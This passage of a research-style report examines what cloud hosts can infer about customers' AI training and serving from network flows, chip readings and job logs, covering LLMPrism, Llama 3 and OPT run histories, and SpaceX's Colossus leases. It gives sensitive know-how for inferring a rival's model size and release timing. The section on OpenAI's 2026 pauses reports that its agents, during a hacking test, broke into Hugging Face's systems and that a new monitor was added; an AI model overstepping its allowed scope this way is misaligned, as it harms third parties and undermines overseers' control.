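Lost or incomplete records can make model-copy traffic look like layer-group traffic. LLMPrism corrects this using the rule that if chip A holds the same part of the model as chip B, and B holds the same part as chip C, then A and C must also hold the same part. It relabels any pair of chips that breaks this rule.

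Finally, LLMPrism rebuilds a timeline for each chip. It uses the burst of model-copy traffic to mark the end of each step, places the other flows between these bursts, and counts the gaps in traffic as time spent calculating.

### How well it worked

Jiang and colleagues tested the grouping on an internal cluster of 2,880 GPUs. LLMPrism found 19 training jobs in one minute of network flows, and the team confirmed the jobs with the people running them.

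The team chose five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each to test the labelling. LLMPrism labelled 100% of the communicating pairs correctly from one minute of flows. Without the correction rule, its accuracy was 96.00% from one minute and 99.61% from ten. To test the timeline, the team ran its own 1,024-GPU job and compared LLMPrism's reconstruction with the job's logs and a detailed software profile. The timing error stayed within 0.3%.

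The 100% figure is for labels on pairs of chips, but the rest of the layout follows almost directly from correct labels. The number of chips in a chain of layer-group connections is the number of pipeline stages, and the number that hold the same part of the model is the number of model copies. If the developer used no other kind of parallelism, dividing the job's total number of chips by the product of these two numbers gives the number of chips that share each layer.

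The team could check the method's results only on internal tenants' jobs, because privacy rules kept it from seeing outside customers' configurations. Five jobs are a small sample, and Jiang and colleagues name only the LLaMA family among the models involved. An outside developer with its own communication software might produce less regular traffic. The tests show that the method can work very well on ordinary jobs, but they don't establish an error rate for the customers whose layouts a competing host would most like to know.

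Alibaba Cloud independently built a system on the same regularities. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025) write in *SkeletonHunter* that the company can't see the composition of its customers' models, so it infers which network paths a job uses from periodic bursts of traffic. The system follows about 2,000 jobs at once on a platform with more than 40,000 GPUs. Its published accuracy figures measure how well it finds network failures, not how often it gets a layout right. They do show that a second large host can use traffic patterns routinely, at scale and without its customers' configuration files.

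### What a layout implies about the model

An observer can infer little about a model's architecture from its layout alone. *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026) tried several layouts for the same LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. In two of them, eight chips held two copies of the model, each split into two pipeline stages. Each stage ran on two chips, which divided the text in one layout and the calculations inside each layer in the other. Utilisation was 43.5% and 40.0%, respectively. An outsider who saw the two layouts could easily have concluded that they belonged to different models.

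A layout also limits a model's size only loosely. For the main stage of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta used 16,384 chips, with 8 chips sharing each layer, 16 pipeline stages and 128 copies of the model. Each copy therefore occupied 128 chips (8 × 16). With 80 GB of memory per chip and 2 bytes per parameter, those chips could hold a model of about 5 trillion parameters, more than 12 times the true size.

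The number of pipeline stages is a better clue to the number of layers, because developers try to give each stage the same amount of work. A model trained with 16 stages probably has a layer count near a multiple of 16. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, two fewer than 128, which is a multiple of 16, because Meta removed one layer from the first stage and one from the last to balance the load.

A change of layout can also reveal a change in the training. To train the model on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, Meta divided each text among 16 groups of chips and cut the number of copies of the model from 128 to 8. A host with flow records would see new groups form and could reasonably guess that long-text training had begun.

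### What flow sizes could add

LLMPrism uses flow sizes only to check whether they repeat, but the sizes could reveal much more. The arithmetic below, which doesn't come from Jiang and colleagues, uses flow sizes calculated from Llama 3.1 405B's published design because Meta hasn't released the actual flow records. It therefore tests how much a host could infer from clean records, and how much a wrong assumption would distort those inferences.

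Layer width is the number of values that represent each token as it passes from one layer to the next. When a pipeline stage finishes a portion of text, it sends these values to the next stage:

bytes per transfer = tokens × layer width × bytes per value

For Llama 3.1 405B, a portion of 8,192 tokens with a width of 16,384 and 2 bytes per value takes up 268 million bytes. If each of the eight chips that share the layer sends an eighth of this, each flow carries about 33.6 million bytes.

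Working backwards, a host would multiply by eight and divide by 2 bytes to get 134 million, the product of the token count and the layer width. As with chip-hours, the host has to guess one factor to find the other. But it has fewer plausible guesses here, because developers tend to choose round numbers. The product is exactly 2²⁷, so the width must be a power of two. A guess of 4,096 tokens gives a width of 32,768, and a guess of 16,384 tokens gives 8,192.

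The traffic between copies of the model reveals how many parameters each chip holds. Meta divided each copy among 8 × 16 = 128 chips, so each chip held about 3.16 billion parameters. At every step, a chip combines its proposed changes to those parameters with the changes from the other copies, then collects the updated weights. With 128 copies and the usual exchange methods, each chip would send about 18.8 GB per step, assuming that each change takes 4 bytes, each weight takes 2 bytes, and both exchanges happen once per step.

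A host that saw 18.8 GB and knew the number formats would correctly estimate that the model had 405 billion parameters. If the host instead assumed a total of 4 bytes per parameter, it would get about 607 billion, and if it assumed 8 bytes, about 304 billion. The estimate would be too high if the software repeated some exchanges within a step.

This range is wide, but it doesn't depend on an assumption about how many tokens the developer used per parameter, which caused most of the error in estimates from chip-hours. The host can also estimate the number of training tokens by dividing the 4.4×10²⁵ FLOP estimated from chip-hours by six times the parameter estimate. This gives between 12 and 24 trillion tokens, and the true figure is 15.6 trillion.

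The number of layers can be estimated from layer width and total parameters. In a standard dense model, each layer has roughly 12 times the square of the width in parameters. A width of 16,384 gives 3.2 billion parameters per layer, and therefore about 126 layers in a model of 405 billion. This matches the actual number exactly, but partly by luck, because the rule slightly overestimates the parameters per layer for this design and ignores those outside the layers. Halving the width to 8,192 would imply about 500 layers, which is implausible, while doubling it to 32,768 would imply about 31, which is unusual for a model of this size but harder to rule out.

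Flow records may also let a host count the training tokens directly. The host can count the copies of the model from the layout, the portions each copy processes per step from the number of transfers between stages, and the steps themselves. If each of 128 copies processes 16 portions of 8,192 tokens in a step, the step covers 16.8 million tokens. The host still has to guess the number of tokens per portion, and portions are harder to count if each chip holds several separate groups of layers, because every portion then passes through the same chip more than once.

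No published experiment has tested these inferences on real flow records. Retransmissions and incomplete captures would make the recorded sizes less accurate, and a single transfer may appear as several flows. Newer hardware could also keep more of the traffic out of these records. NVIDIA's rack-sized systems connect 72 chips directly, so exchanges that once crossed a switch in the host's main network can stay inside the rack.

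### What remains in coarser records

How often a host takes readings matters most for patterns that repeat with each training step. At the utilisation Meta reported, a step of Llama 3.1 405B should have taken about six seconds. Liu and colleagues put the typical step on Alibaba's platform at around 30 seconds. Readings taken once a second could show both cycles. Readings taken every 10 seconds would still show the 30-second cycle, but would miss the six-second cycle or make it look slower.

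Weiss and colleagues found that 100 averages per job worked as well as 1,000, but this does not show that hourly averages would be enough for a frontier run. The MIT jobs were much smaller, and each average covered a hundredth of a job whatever its length. A 54-day run has almost 1,300 hourly averages, but each covers hundreds of steps and so removes the rise and fall within each step. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, two of the three most useful features were the variances of chip activity and power, and hourly averages would hide most of both.

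Average levels are preserved much better. On the Perlmutter supercomputer, Cankur and colleagues estimated the arithmetic speed of chips by multiplying their peak speed by the fraction of time their arithmetic units were active. They estimated memory traffic in the same way and compared the two to decide whether arithmetic or memory limited each job. Memory limited 81% of jobs.

A host that keeps hourly averages of arithmetic activity could use this method to measure utilisation instead of guessing it. This would help most with smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B, where the 40% guess was furthest off. The measured figure would still tend to exceed MFU, because it includes the time the arithmetic units spend repeating calculations to save memory.

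Hourly energy totals can be accurate too. Many chips keep a running count of the energy they have used, so the difference between two readings gives the exact total, however far apart they are. The total doesn't show how power varied between readings. Jain and colleagues found that a single average, median or peak figure was not enough to characterise a program, so they recorded the whole distribution.

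Short jobs leave almost no trace in hourly records. More than half the containers (isolated software environments) on Alibaba's training platform lasted less than an hour, and Liu and colleagues say the less powerful ones, which tend to be the shortest, are mostly used for debugging and testing. Cankur and colleagues excluded jobs shorter than three minutes because they had at most 18 readings, too few to analyse. At one reading an hour, the same standard would exclude every job shorter than 18 hours. Hosts and inspectors using hourly records could therefore miss much of a developer's experimentation but still easily find a large pretraining run.

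Hourly network totals reveal more than hourly chip readings if the host keeps a separate total for each pair of machines. LLMPrism's grouping step requires only a record of which chips communicate, so it would still work at the level of machines. The host might also distinguish synchronisation traffic from pipeline traffic by volume. In the Llama example, a chip sends about 35 times as much data per step to synchronise copies as it sends to the next pipeline stage, though the ratio falls if each chip holds several groups of layers. However, hourly totals would not show individual transfer sizes, so the host could not use them to calculate layer width. To estimate parameters from an hourly total, the host would first have to know how many steps took place in the hour.

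The interval between readings still matters when a meter covers a whole site. Meta reported that its data centre's power draw could jump or fall by tens of megawatts as tens of thousands of chips calculated and waited in unison. A fast meter at the site's grid connection could therefore detect synchronised training, and perhaps the length of a step, while an hourly meter would record only a large, steady load.

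The following table combines the published results with the inferences above.

| Record kept | What it can still reveal | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Every network flow, with its size | Jobs, layout and step times; possibly layer width and parameter count | Traffic inside a machine or rack |
| Chip readings every second | Training or other work; steps of several seconds | Individual exchanges between chips |
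| Chip readings every 10 seconds | Whether arithmetic or memory is the limit; memory in use; steps longer than about 20 seconds | Shorter steps |
| Hourly averages for each chip | Average arithmetic speed, energy and memory in use | All steps and most short jobs |
| Hourly traffic between each pair of machines | Which machines work together; possibly the number of copies | Transfer sizes, and so layer width |
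| Hourly site power | Approximate scale and duration, if the site has one tenant | The division into jobs and any sign of architecture |

### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of the reasoning so far assumes a dense model. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are usually on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. This happens in every layer that has experts, and the amount of data depends on which experts process the tokens.

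LLMPrism should still be able to group chips by job when they train a mixture-of-experts model, since the chips in a job would communicate even more. Its later steps are less certain to work. Traffic between experts could fill the quiet gaps that separate the stages of a training step. Because this traffic varies in size, it would also pass LLMPrism's test for traffic between model copies, so the system might count chips that hold different experts as copies of one another. Jiang and colleagues don't report a separate test on a mixture-of-experts model.

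Even the number of copies can differ between parts of a model. DeepSeek split DeepSeek-V3 into 16 pipeline stages and spread each stage's experts over 64 chips. Its 2,048 chips therefore held two copies of each expert but 128 copies of the parts that every token uses. A host that applied either number to the whole model would get the parameter count badly wrong.

If the host could separate these kinds of traffic, though, it would learn about the model's total parameter count, which chip-hours can't reveal. Model-copy traffic depends on that total because the chips have to synchronise all the experts, including those that a given token doesn't use. With good flow records, the host might estimate the total from this traffic, the token count from the number of steps, and the active parameters from the training compute. The expert traffic would give a further check, since its volume per token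 grows with the layer width and the number of experts each token uses.

Chip readings could offer a cruder sign. Popular experts get more tokens, so the chips that hold them may be busier than others. Cankur and colleagues measured this kind of unevenness by comparing the total activity of a job's chips with the total if every chip were as active as the busiest one. They note that longer time windows smooth out short bursts. Since the popular experts can change from one batch to the next, hourly averages would probably hide most of the unevenness. Developers also try to spread tokens evenly. A faulty chip or a badly divided dense model can produce the same pattern.

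### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning lacks the steady rhythm of pretraining because it includes periods of text generation. Jain and colleagues recorded power readings during generation with a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters. The chip spent about a second processing the prompt, which is heavy on arithmetic, then roughly two more seconds generating the answer, with a very different power profile. Attempts at a task in reinforcement learning also vary in length, so some chips finish early and wait.

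If a developer alternates between generating outputs and updating the model on the same chips, an hourly average mixes the two activities and may resemble neither. If separate groups of chips do the two jobs at the same time, a host would see one group that looks like ordinary training and another that looks like a service for users but has little traffic to the outside world.

LLMPrism also assumes that the layout stays fixed from the start of a job and that each chip keeps the same partners. A developer that moves chips between generation and training as demand changes would violate both assumptions. The host would then have to analyse each arrangement separately, and might have only a few minutes of traffic for some of them.

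With separate groups, however, the training chips have to send the new weights to the chips that generate text after an update. For a model of 405 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, one full set of weights is 810 GB. These transfers would stand out from the small volume of text that otherwise passes between the groups. The host could use their size to estimate the total parameter count, including every expert in a mixture-of-experts model. If the host didn't know whether the developer used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, the estimate could be off by a factor of two.

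## Published run histories as evidence of progress and release dates

Start, stop and restart times are among the simplest records a host keeps. An observer could use them to follow a run day by day, and perhaps to predict when the model will be released. A few developers have published enough of a run's history to test this.

### Stops and restarts in the Llama 3 run

Meta published figures for 54 days of pretraining Llama 3.1 405B. Training stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Meta planned 47 of these stops, and the other 419 were unexpected. The planned stops were for maintenance, such as firmware upgrades, or for an operator to change the configuration or dataset. The table groups the causes Meta listed. Its last column is an inference, because Meta ran the cluster itself and had no outside host.

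| Cause | Stops | Share | Would a host probably know the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and their memory | 268 | 64% | Yes, in most cases |
| Software bugs and dependencies | 56 | 13% | No |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% | Yes |
| Unplanned machine maintenance | 32 | 8% | Yes |
| Other parts of the machine | 21 | 5% | Yes |
| Communication timeouts of unknown cause | 7 | 2% | No |

Meta attributes 58.7% of the 419 stops to chip faults. It lists the 148 stops caused by faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 is 35% of 419. Correcting this raises the share for all chip faults to 64%.

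Meta's run was very stable despite stopping 466 times. Software handled nearly all the restarts, engineers had to step in significantly only three times, and the chips did useful training more than 90% of the time. Meta saw few loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error, and never had to intervene to correct divergence, in which the error keeps growing instead of falling. An outsider who saw only the stops might conclude that the run was in trouble.

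On the table's assumptions, a host could explain and discard 356 of the 419 unexpected stops. That would leave 63 unexpected stops and up to 47 planned ones, or up to about two a day. None of these was a response to a diverging model, so they would all have been false alarms for a host that treated every unexplained stop as a sign of instability.

The total number of stops depends mostly on the size of the cluster. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses a rate of one failure per 50,000 hours for a single H100. At that rate, 16,384 chips would fail about 425 times in 54 days, close to Meta's 419 unexpected stops. Epoch AI may have taken its rate partly from this same run, in which case the match does little to confirm the rate.

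Deliberate changes to the run are better evidence of progress. After 2.87 trillion tokens, 18% of the total, Meta doubled the amount of text in each training step to 16 million tokens. Unless the number of chips also changed, each step would have taken about twice as long, and a host timing the steps would have noticed.

The switch to long texts is even more useful, because it came near the end. Meta used about 800 billion tokens for this stage, roughly 5% of the total. At the lowest utilisation it reported, 16,384 chips would need just under four days for the basic arithmetic, and longer with the extra attention calculations. A host that recognised the new layout could therefore have guessed that pretraining would finish within about a week. The same guess might work for other developers. Meta left long texts until last because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of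 the text's length, which is true of any model with standard attention.

### Broken chips and failing models

Meta's earlier model OPT-175B had a much less stable run. Meta trained it on 992 NVIDIA A100 chips and released the on-call engineers' 114-page logbook. *OPT-175B*, a reference page on Glenn Lockwood's website, dates the run from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. The page also identifies the host as Microsoft Azure, based on terms in the logbook, so another company held records of this run.

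In the paper that introduced the OPT model, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) count at least 35 manual restarts due to hardware failures. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines and removed the faulty ones. They replaced more than 100 machines in two months, so Zhang and colleagues estimate that the run also restarted automatically more than 70 times. A survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), finds more than 40 interruptions in two weeks of Meta's records.

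Other restarts happened because the model's error diverged, not because a machine broke. The engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. They also tried a different training algorithm, which they soon abandoned, and a newer version of the training software. The paper doesn't give the number of restarts that followed a divergence.

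Both kinds of restart can look the same in a scheduling record. One job ends, another begins on about the same number of chips, and the new job loads a checkpoint. A host would need further evidence to tell which kind occurred.

A replaced machine is good evidence of a hardware fault. A restart on the same machines may mean the model was failing, but a software bug or a new dataset can also cause one.

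The age of the checkpoint a run resumes from is probably a better clue to why it restarted. The OPT engineers resumed from the last checkpoint after a hardware failure, but chose an earlier one after a divergence. A host could look for this difference if its storage logs show which file a job read.

Broken hardware can also damage the model. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes how ByteRobust, a system from the Chinese company ByteDance, detects faults that produce no error message. It checks for fivefold jumps in the loss (the model's error) or in the size of the proposed weight changes. A faulty chip can therefore cause a loss spike, and even a developer with full training logs may not know at first whether the hardware or something else caused it.

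These silent faults aren't rare. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones over three months, so about 13% were implicit. It attributes these failures to 9,600 GPUs that trained productively 97% of the time. That would mean a failure every three minutes, so the counts probably cover many separate jobs.

The length of an interruption isn't enough to establish its cause either. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024) reports restart times at Shanghai AI Laboratory. After faults in NVLink, the connection between chips in a machine, the median restart took 0.2 minutes and the average 96 minutes. After assertion errors, which occur when one of the software's own checks fails, the median was 1.6 minutes and the average 186. On a shared cluster, the wait may also depend on other users. *Salamandra Technical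 Report* (2025), which describes the training of a family of language models, notes that each new job had to queue until enough machines were free.

A host could also compare the number of restarts with the number it would expect from hardware failures alone. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that H100s run twice as long between failures as A100s. Combined with Epoch AI's rate, this gives one failure per 25,000 hours for an A100, or about 60 failures for OPT's 992 chips in 63 days. Zhang and colleagues' figures add up to about 105 hardware restarts. A host that expected only 60 might have wrongly attributed the other 45 to the model.

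OPT's history also shows that a forecast of the finishing date can be far too early. At the highest speed that Zhang and colleagues report, the chips could have done the run's 4.3×10²³ FLOP in 34 days, but the run took 63. Even a host that knew the planned total compute would have predicted the end four weeks too early if it had assumed that speed. A forecast for Llama 3 would have been more accurate because that run lost so little time, but the host would still have needed to know how many tokens Meta planned to use.

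### Signs of a run's stage

Hu and colleagues studied every job run from March to August 2023 on two clusters used to develop language models, which had 4,704 A100 GPUs in total. They used the scheduler's job logs, along with hardware readings taken every 15 seconds. On the cluster named Kalos, pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs but used 94.0% of GPU time. Evaluation, which tests partly trained models on sets of questions, made up 92.9% of jobs and used 0.8% of GPU time.

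Pretraining jobs often needed over 100 GPUs, while evaluation jobs typically needed fewer than four, so pretraining is easy to find by size. It is harder to find by duration. Failures kept cutting pretraining short, so fewer than 5% of jobs lasted longer than a day, and a run that takes weeks appears in the scheduling record as a chain of much shorter jobs. An observer has to join these jobs together to date the run's beginning or end.

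A job's final status is also a poor measure of how well training is going. About 40% of jobs failed, and the jobs that completed used only 20% to 30% of GPU resources. The type of failure is a better indicator of a run's stage. Mistakes in the developers' scripts caused 73% of the failures that Hu and colleagues list, typically within two minutes of the start. Infrastructure faults caused only 11%, but they often occurred hours into a job, and the jobs they ended accounted for 82% of the GPU time lost. Many quick failures on a large block of chips would suggest that a developer is still setting up a run, and a long job that ends in a chip fault would suggest that the run is under way.

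Evaluation jobs could be an even better guide to progress. The laboratory tested every pretraining checkpoint on around 60 datasets and typically submitted the jobs as a batch, so each batch would mark one checkpoint. If the developer saved checkpoints at regular intervals, a host could count the batches to measure how far training had come. A late batch might mean that the run had gone back to an earlier checkpoint and was repeating work. When the batches stopped, pretraining would have either finished or paused.

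This inference hasn't been tested on a host's records, and several things could weaken it. Evaluation jobs waited longest in the queue, so a batch might run well after its checkpoint. Hu and colleagues also classified the jobs partly by their names, which an outsider may not see. They later built a system that combines evaluations into fewer jobs, which would make the pattern harder to see. And if a developer rents whole machines and schedules its own jobs, the host has to rely on chip readings or network traffic.

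Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In each round, the latest model typically generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and Meta used the best ones to train the next version. A host would see text generation followed by a short training job, repeated each round. If it knew how many rounds a developer usually needed, it could count them to estimate how close the model was to release. The rounds wouldn't be so clearly divided if the developer relied on one long period of reinforcement learning.

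### From the end of pretraining to release

If an observer knew exactly when pretraining ended, how well it could predict the release date would depend on how much the gap between the two dates varies. Few developers publish both dates. The table lists five models with exact or approximate dates for both.

| Model | End of training | Release | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, as ChatGPT | Early 2022 | 30 November 2022 | About 240 to 330 |
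| OPT-175B | 6 January 2022 | 3 May 2022 | 117 |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 195 to 225 |
| Grok 3 | Early January 2025 at the latest | 17 February 2025 | About 45 or more |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 March 2026 at the latest | 23 April 2026 | 30 or more |

The dates vary in quality. ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"* places the end of GPT-3.5's training in early 2022. ChatGPT launched as a product that November, but this may not have been the model's first release. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report gives only the month that model's training ended. Hugging Face's *OPT* gives the exact release date for OPT.

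The end dates for the two recent models are announcement dates, so pretraining may have finished earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* reports Musk's statement that his company xAI had completed Grok 3's pretraining. For GPT-5.5, Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* reports that Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI had completed the "initial development" of a model codenamed Spud. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* describes this as the end of pretraining.

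OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives the release date, but the evidence that Spud is GPT‑5.5 is weaker. In *GPT5.5 released*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant doubted that they were the same model because a month seemed too short for post-training and testing. According to another comment, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had confirmed that they were.

If each uncertain gap is set to its midpoint or minimum, the five gaps range from 30 to about 290 days, with a median of 117, a mean of 138 and a standard deviation of 110. A forecast using the full range would span more than eight months.

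Even this window would often miss. If the next gap comes from the same distribution as n earlier ones, the chance that it falls between the smallest and largest of them is (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1). For five gaps, this is two-thirds. Using only the two recent gaps would narrow the window to 15 days but reduce the chance to one-third.

On 24 March 2026, an observer using the other four gaps would have predicted that OpenAI would release GPT-5.5 between 8 May 2026 and early January 2027. OpenAI released it on 23 April, before that window opened. The prediction might have been better with pretraining's true end date, because the window would have opened earlier if pretraining had finished before the announcement.

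The gaps may have become shorter since 2022, but two cases can't establish a trend, and they aren't a fair sample because a company has more reason to announce the end of pretraining when a release is near. Musk added that Grok 3 was coming soon, and Altman expected a very strong model in "a few weeks". A host that sees every run would also see models that take much longer or never come out, so the true spread is probably wider than the table shows.

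Altman's remark was a much better guide than the four earlier gaps. A host can infer from the end of pretraining that a release has become possible, but it needs other records, such as bookings of serving capacity, to narrow the date. The closure of OpenAI's video app Sora could be another clue, since The Decoder reports that it was partly meant to free computing capacity for Spud. A host might have seen those chips switch from serving videos to other work, but that alone would not have been enough to work out when the new model would launch.

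### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its research and training. It later described the pauses in two posts, so readers can compare what the public knew with what a host would probably have seen.

On 7 August, Axios reported a pause in the development of Astra, OpenAI's next model, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The pause in reinforcement learning became public on 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and in press reports such as Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September.

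The last column of the table is inference, since no host has published its records of these weeks.

| Event | Date OpenAI described it | What a host's records would probably have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Research jobs that could run code or reach the Internet stopped right after the incident | 18 August | Many separate jobs ending together, and less outside traffic |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release stopped for two weeks | 18 August | Less generation of text and fewer transfers of new weights, from the first day |
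| The largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold | 18 August | Possibly nothing, unless the host knew which chips were set aside for it |
| That large run restarted on 28 August | 1 September | A very large job starting on 28 August |

OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, so the pause must have begun at least 14 days before the post. A host that recognised the changes immediately would have known about the pause at least that far ahead, and about the 28 August restart four days before the post.

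However, the change would have been hard to recognise, because the chips may not have been idle. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations and let some research jobs resume under new controls. It could have used the free chips for this work or to serve users. A host would then have seen a different mix of jobs, but the site's total power draw might have looked normal.

The reason for the pause would have been harder still to infer. Developers also stop reinforcement learning when a run finishes or its software needs repair. But the first stops affected many jobs at once, which a broken chip in one run would not explain. When the jobs resumed, OpenAI had isolated more of them from the Internet. A host that compared outside traffic before and after the pause could have guessed that OpenAI had a security problem. If the host also knew about the attack on Hugging Face, the guess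 would have been fairly easy.

A host could easily have mispredicted Astra's release from the hold, because the larger runs that OpenAI held back longest were for future versions of Astra. On 1 September, four days after the large run restarted, OpenAI said it planned to release Astra soon. Someone who knew only that the biggest run had been waiting would probably have expected a much longer delay.

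OpenAI's new monitoring system would also have made comparisons with earlier runs less reliable. The system checks a model's activity while the model works, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored. The same amount of reinforcement learning would therefore have used more chip-hours after the pause, and a host that didn't know about the monitoring might have attributed the increase to a larger run.

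The same records could help an inspector check a developer's promised pause. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay Astra's release. The government could have used a host's records to look for large reinforcement learning jobs during the two weeks, though only on that host's chips. It would also have needed OpenAI to say which jobs the pause covered, because OpenAI stopped only some of its training. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, but a host would have been unlikely to notice their absence among the many small jobs a developer starts and stops every day.

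## Evidence from cloud hosts that compete with their customers

SpaceX rents chips to two companies whose AI models compete with its own. It acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and now develops xAI's model, Grok, in data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee. In May 2026 it leased the first of these data centers, Colossus 1, to Anthropic, which develops Claude. A host that competes with its customer has a commercial reason to study the customer's records, as well as the means to do so.

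### The Colossus leases

CNA reported on 6 May that Anthropic would use all of Colossus 1, which houses more than 220,000 NVIDIA processors, and would gain 300 megawatts of capacity within a month. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, puts the figure at about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2. Anthropic therefore seems to have roughly 100,000 GPUs on Colossus 2, where SpaceX was then training Grok 5.

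Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026. The full term would total nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), but either side can leave much sooner. The original filing, which Willison (2026) quotes, let either party end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The June amendment delays this right until after the first three months, so the shortest possible term is about six months. Musk similarly described the deal as "a 180 day lease" in posts on X, which the financial newsletter capefearadvisors quotes in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*.

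SpaceX signed a similar agreement with Google in June. According to The Next Web, Google will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 GPUs. Google called this bridge capacity for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses. Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute* reports that Google's obligation depended on SpaceX delivering the chips by 30 September. Fortune (2026) calculates that the two contracts could bring SpaceX about $26 billion a year, more than its total 2025 revenue.

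SpaceX had spare chips because of limited demand and technical problems. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* quotes an analyst who said Grok never gained enough users to fill Colossus 1's capacity, while Anthropic was short of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays when linking the site to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. An ageing network and a mixture of chip generations made the problem worse.

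These faults matter less for serving a finished model, because each copy can run on a small group of chips without waiting for the rest. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly to serve Claude subscribers.

### What the filing says about Anthropic's data

In summarizing the agreements for investors, SpaceX says that the customer keeps ownership of its content, AI models and "related data". SpaceX doesn't say whether "related data" includes the readings that its own power meters and network switches collect. Even if the customer owned those readings, that wouldn't necessarily stop SpaceX from looking at them.

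The summary doesn't set out rules on monitoring or confidentiality, but the agreements may still contain them, since a summary for investors covers mainly price, length and the right to leave. The full text would show whether they do. On 29 May, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX what consideration it had given to filing the Anthropic agreement, according to capefearadvisors.

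Anthropic's rivals also learned from the public listing how many chips the company had rented, what it paid and how soon it could lose them. Securities law requires a company that sells shares to describe its important contracts, so these details became public without SpaceX inferring or misusing anything. A confidentiality clause would normally make an exception for disclosures the law requires.

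SpaceX has been more open about wanting data from another customer. In April 2026 it agreed to supply computing capacity to Cursor, which makes AI coding software, and obtained an option to buy the company. According to the amendment, Cursor's records of developers' prompts, revisions and design decisions should improve the training of Grok. SpaceX has since bought Cursor. Cursor agreed to the arrangement, so this isn't misuse, but it shows how much a host can value information from a company it supplies.

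### What a serving load reveals

If Anthropic uses Colossus mainly to serve Claude, SpaceX can learn more about demand than about training. Chip activity and power use would show how the load changes by hour and day of the week, how close the chips come to their limit, whether usage is growing, and whether a new product has caused a jump.

Some of this information is also public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80 times in the first quarter, when the company had planned for 10. On the day it announced the lease, Anthropic doubled the usage limits for its coding product on paid plans and removed peak-hour limits for some subscribers. Only a host could measure how the load responded from hour to hour. On Colossus, those measurements would have been hard to interpret at first because Anthropic was still moving onto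 the chips.

SpaceX also sees only the part of Claude's traffic that Anthropic sends to it, which may not be typical. capefearadvisors argues that Anthropic would fill capacity it owns or has already paid for before using an expensive rental. If so, usage at Colossus would rise and fall more sharply than total demand. Suppose Anthropic needed 1,000 units of capacity and rented the last 200 from SpaceX. A 10% fall in demand would cut the load at SpaceX by half, and if SpaceX assumed its own site was representative, it would estimate the fall at five times its actual size.

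Serving records still contain some information about the model. The number of chips running each copy sets a loose upper limit on the model's size. The host might also notice when Anthropic installs a new model with a different layout. But if Anthropic trained the model elsewhere, the host couldn't see when pretraining ended, how many times training restarted or how much compute it used in total.

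### Hosts that are also investors

The large cloud companies have closer relationships with the developers they host. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what the documents contained. The table combines the report's figures, which come from press coverage up to January 2025, with the SpaceX leases.

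| Host and customer | Host's own models | Host's investment in the customer | Customer's payments or commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and Anthropic | Grok | None among the disclosed lease terms | $1.25 billion a month |
| SpaceX and Google | Grok | None among the disclosed lease terms | $920 million a month from October 2026 |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Phi | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Titan, Nova | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
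| Google and Anthropic | Gemini | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The staff found that the partnerships gave hosts access to sensitive technical and business information that others might not have. At least one host could see its partner's customer counts, and one received weekly data on revenue trends. At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance information. Multiple partnerships also gave the host access to core technology, such as models, training methods or source code.

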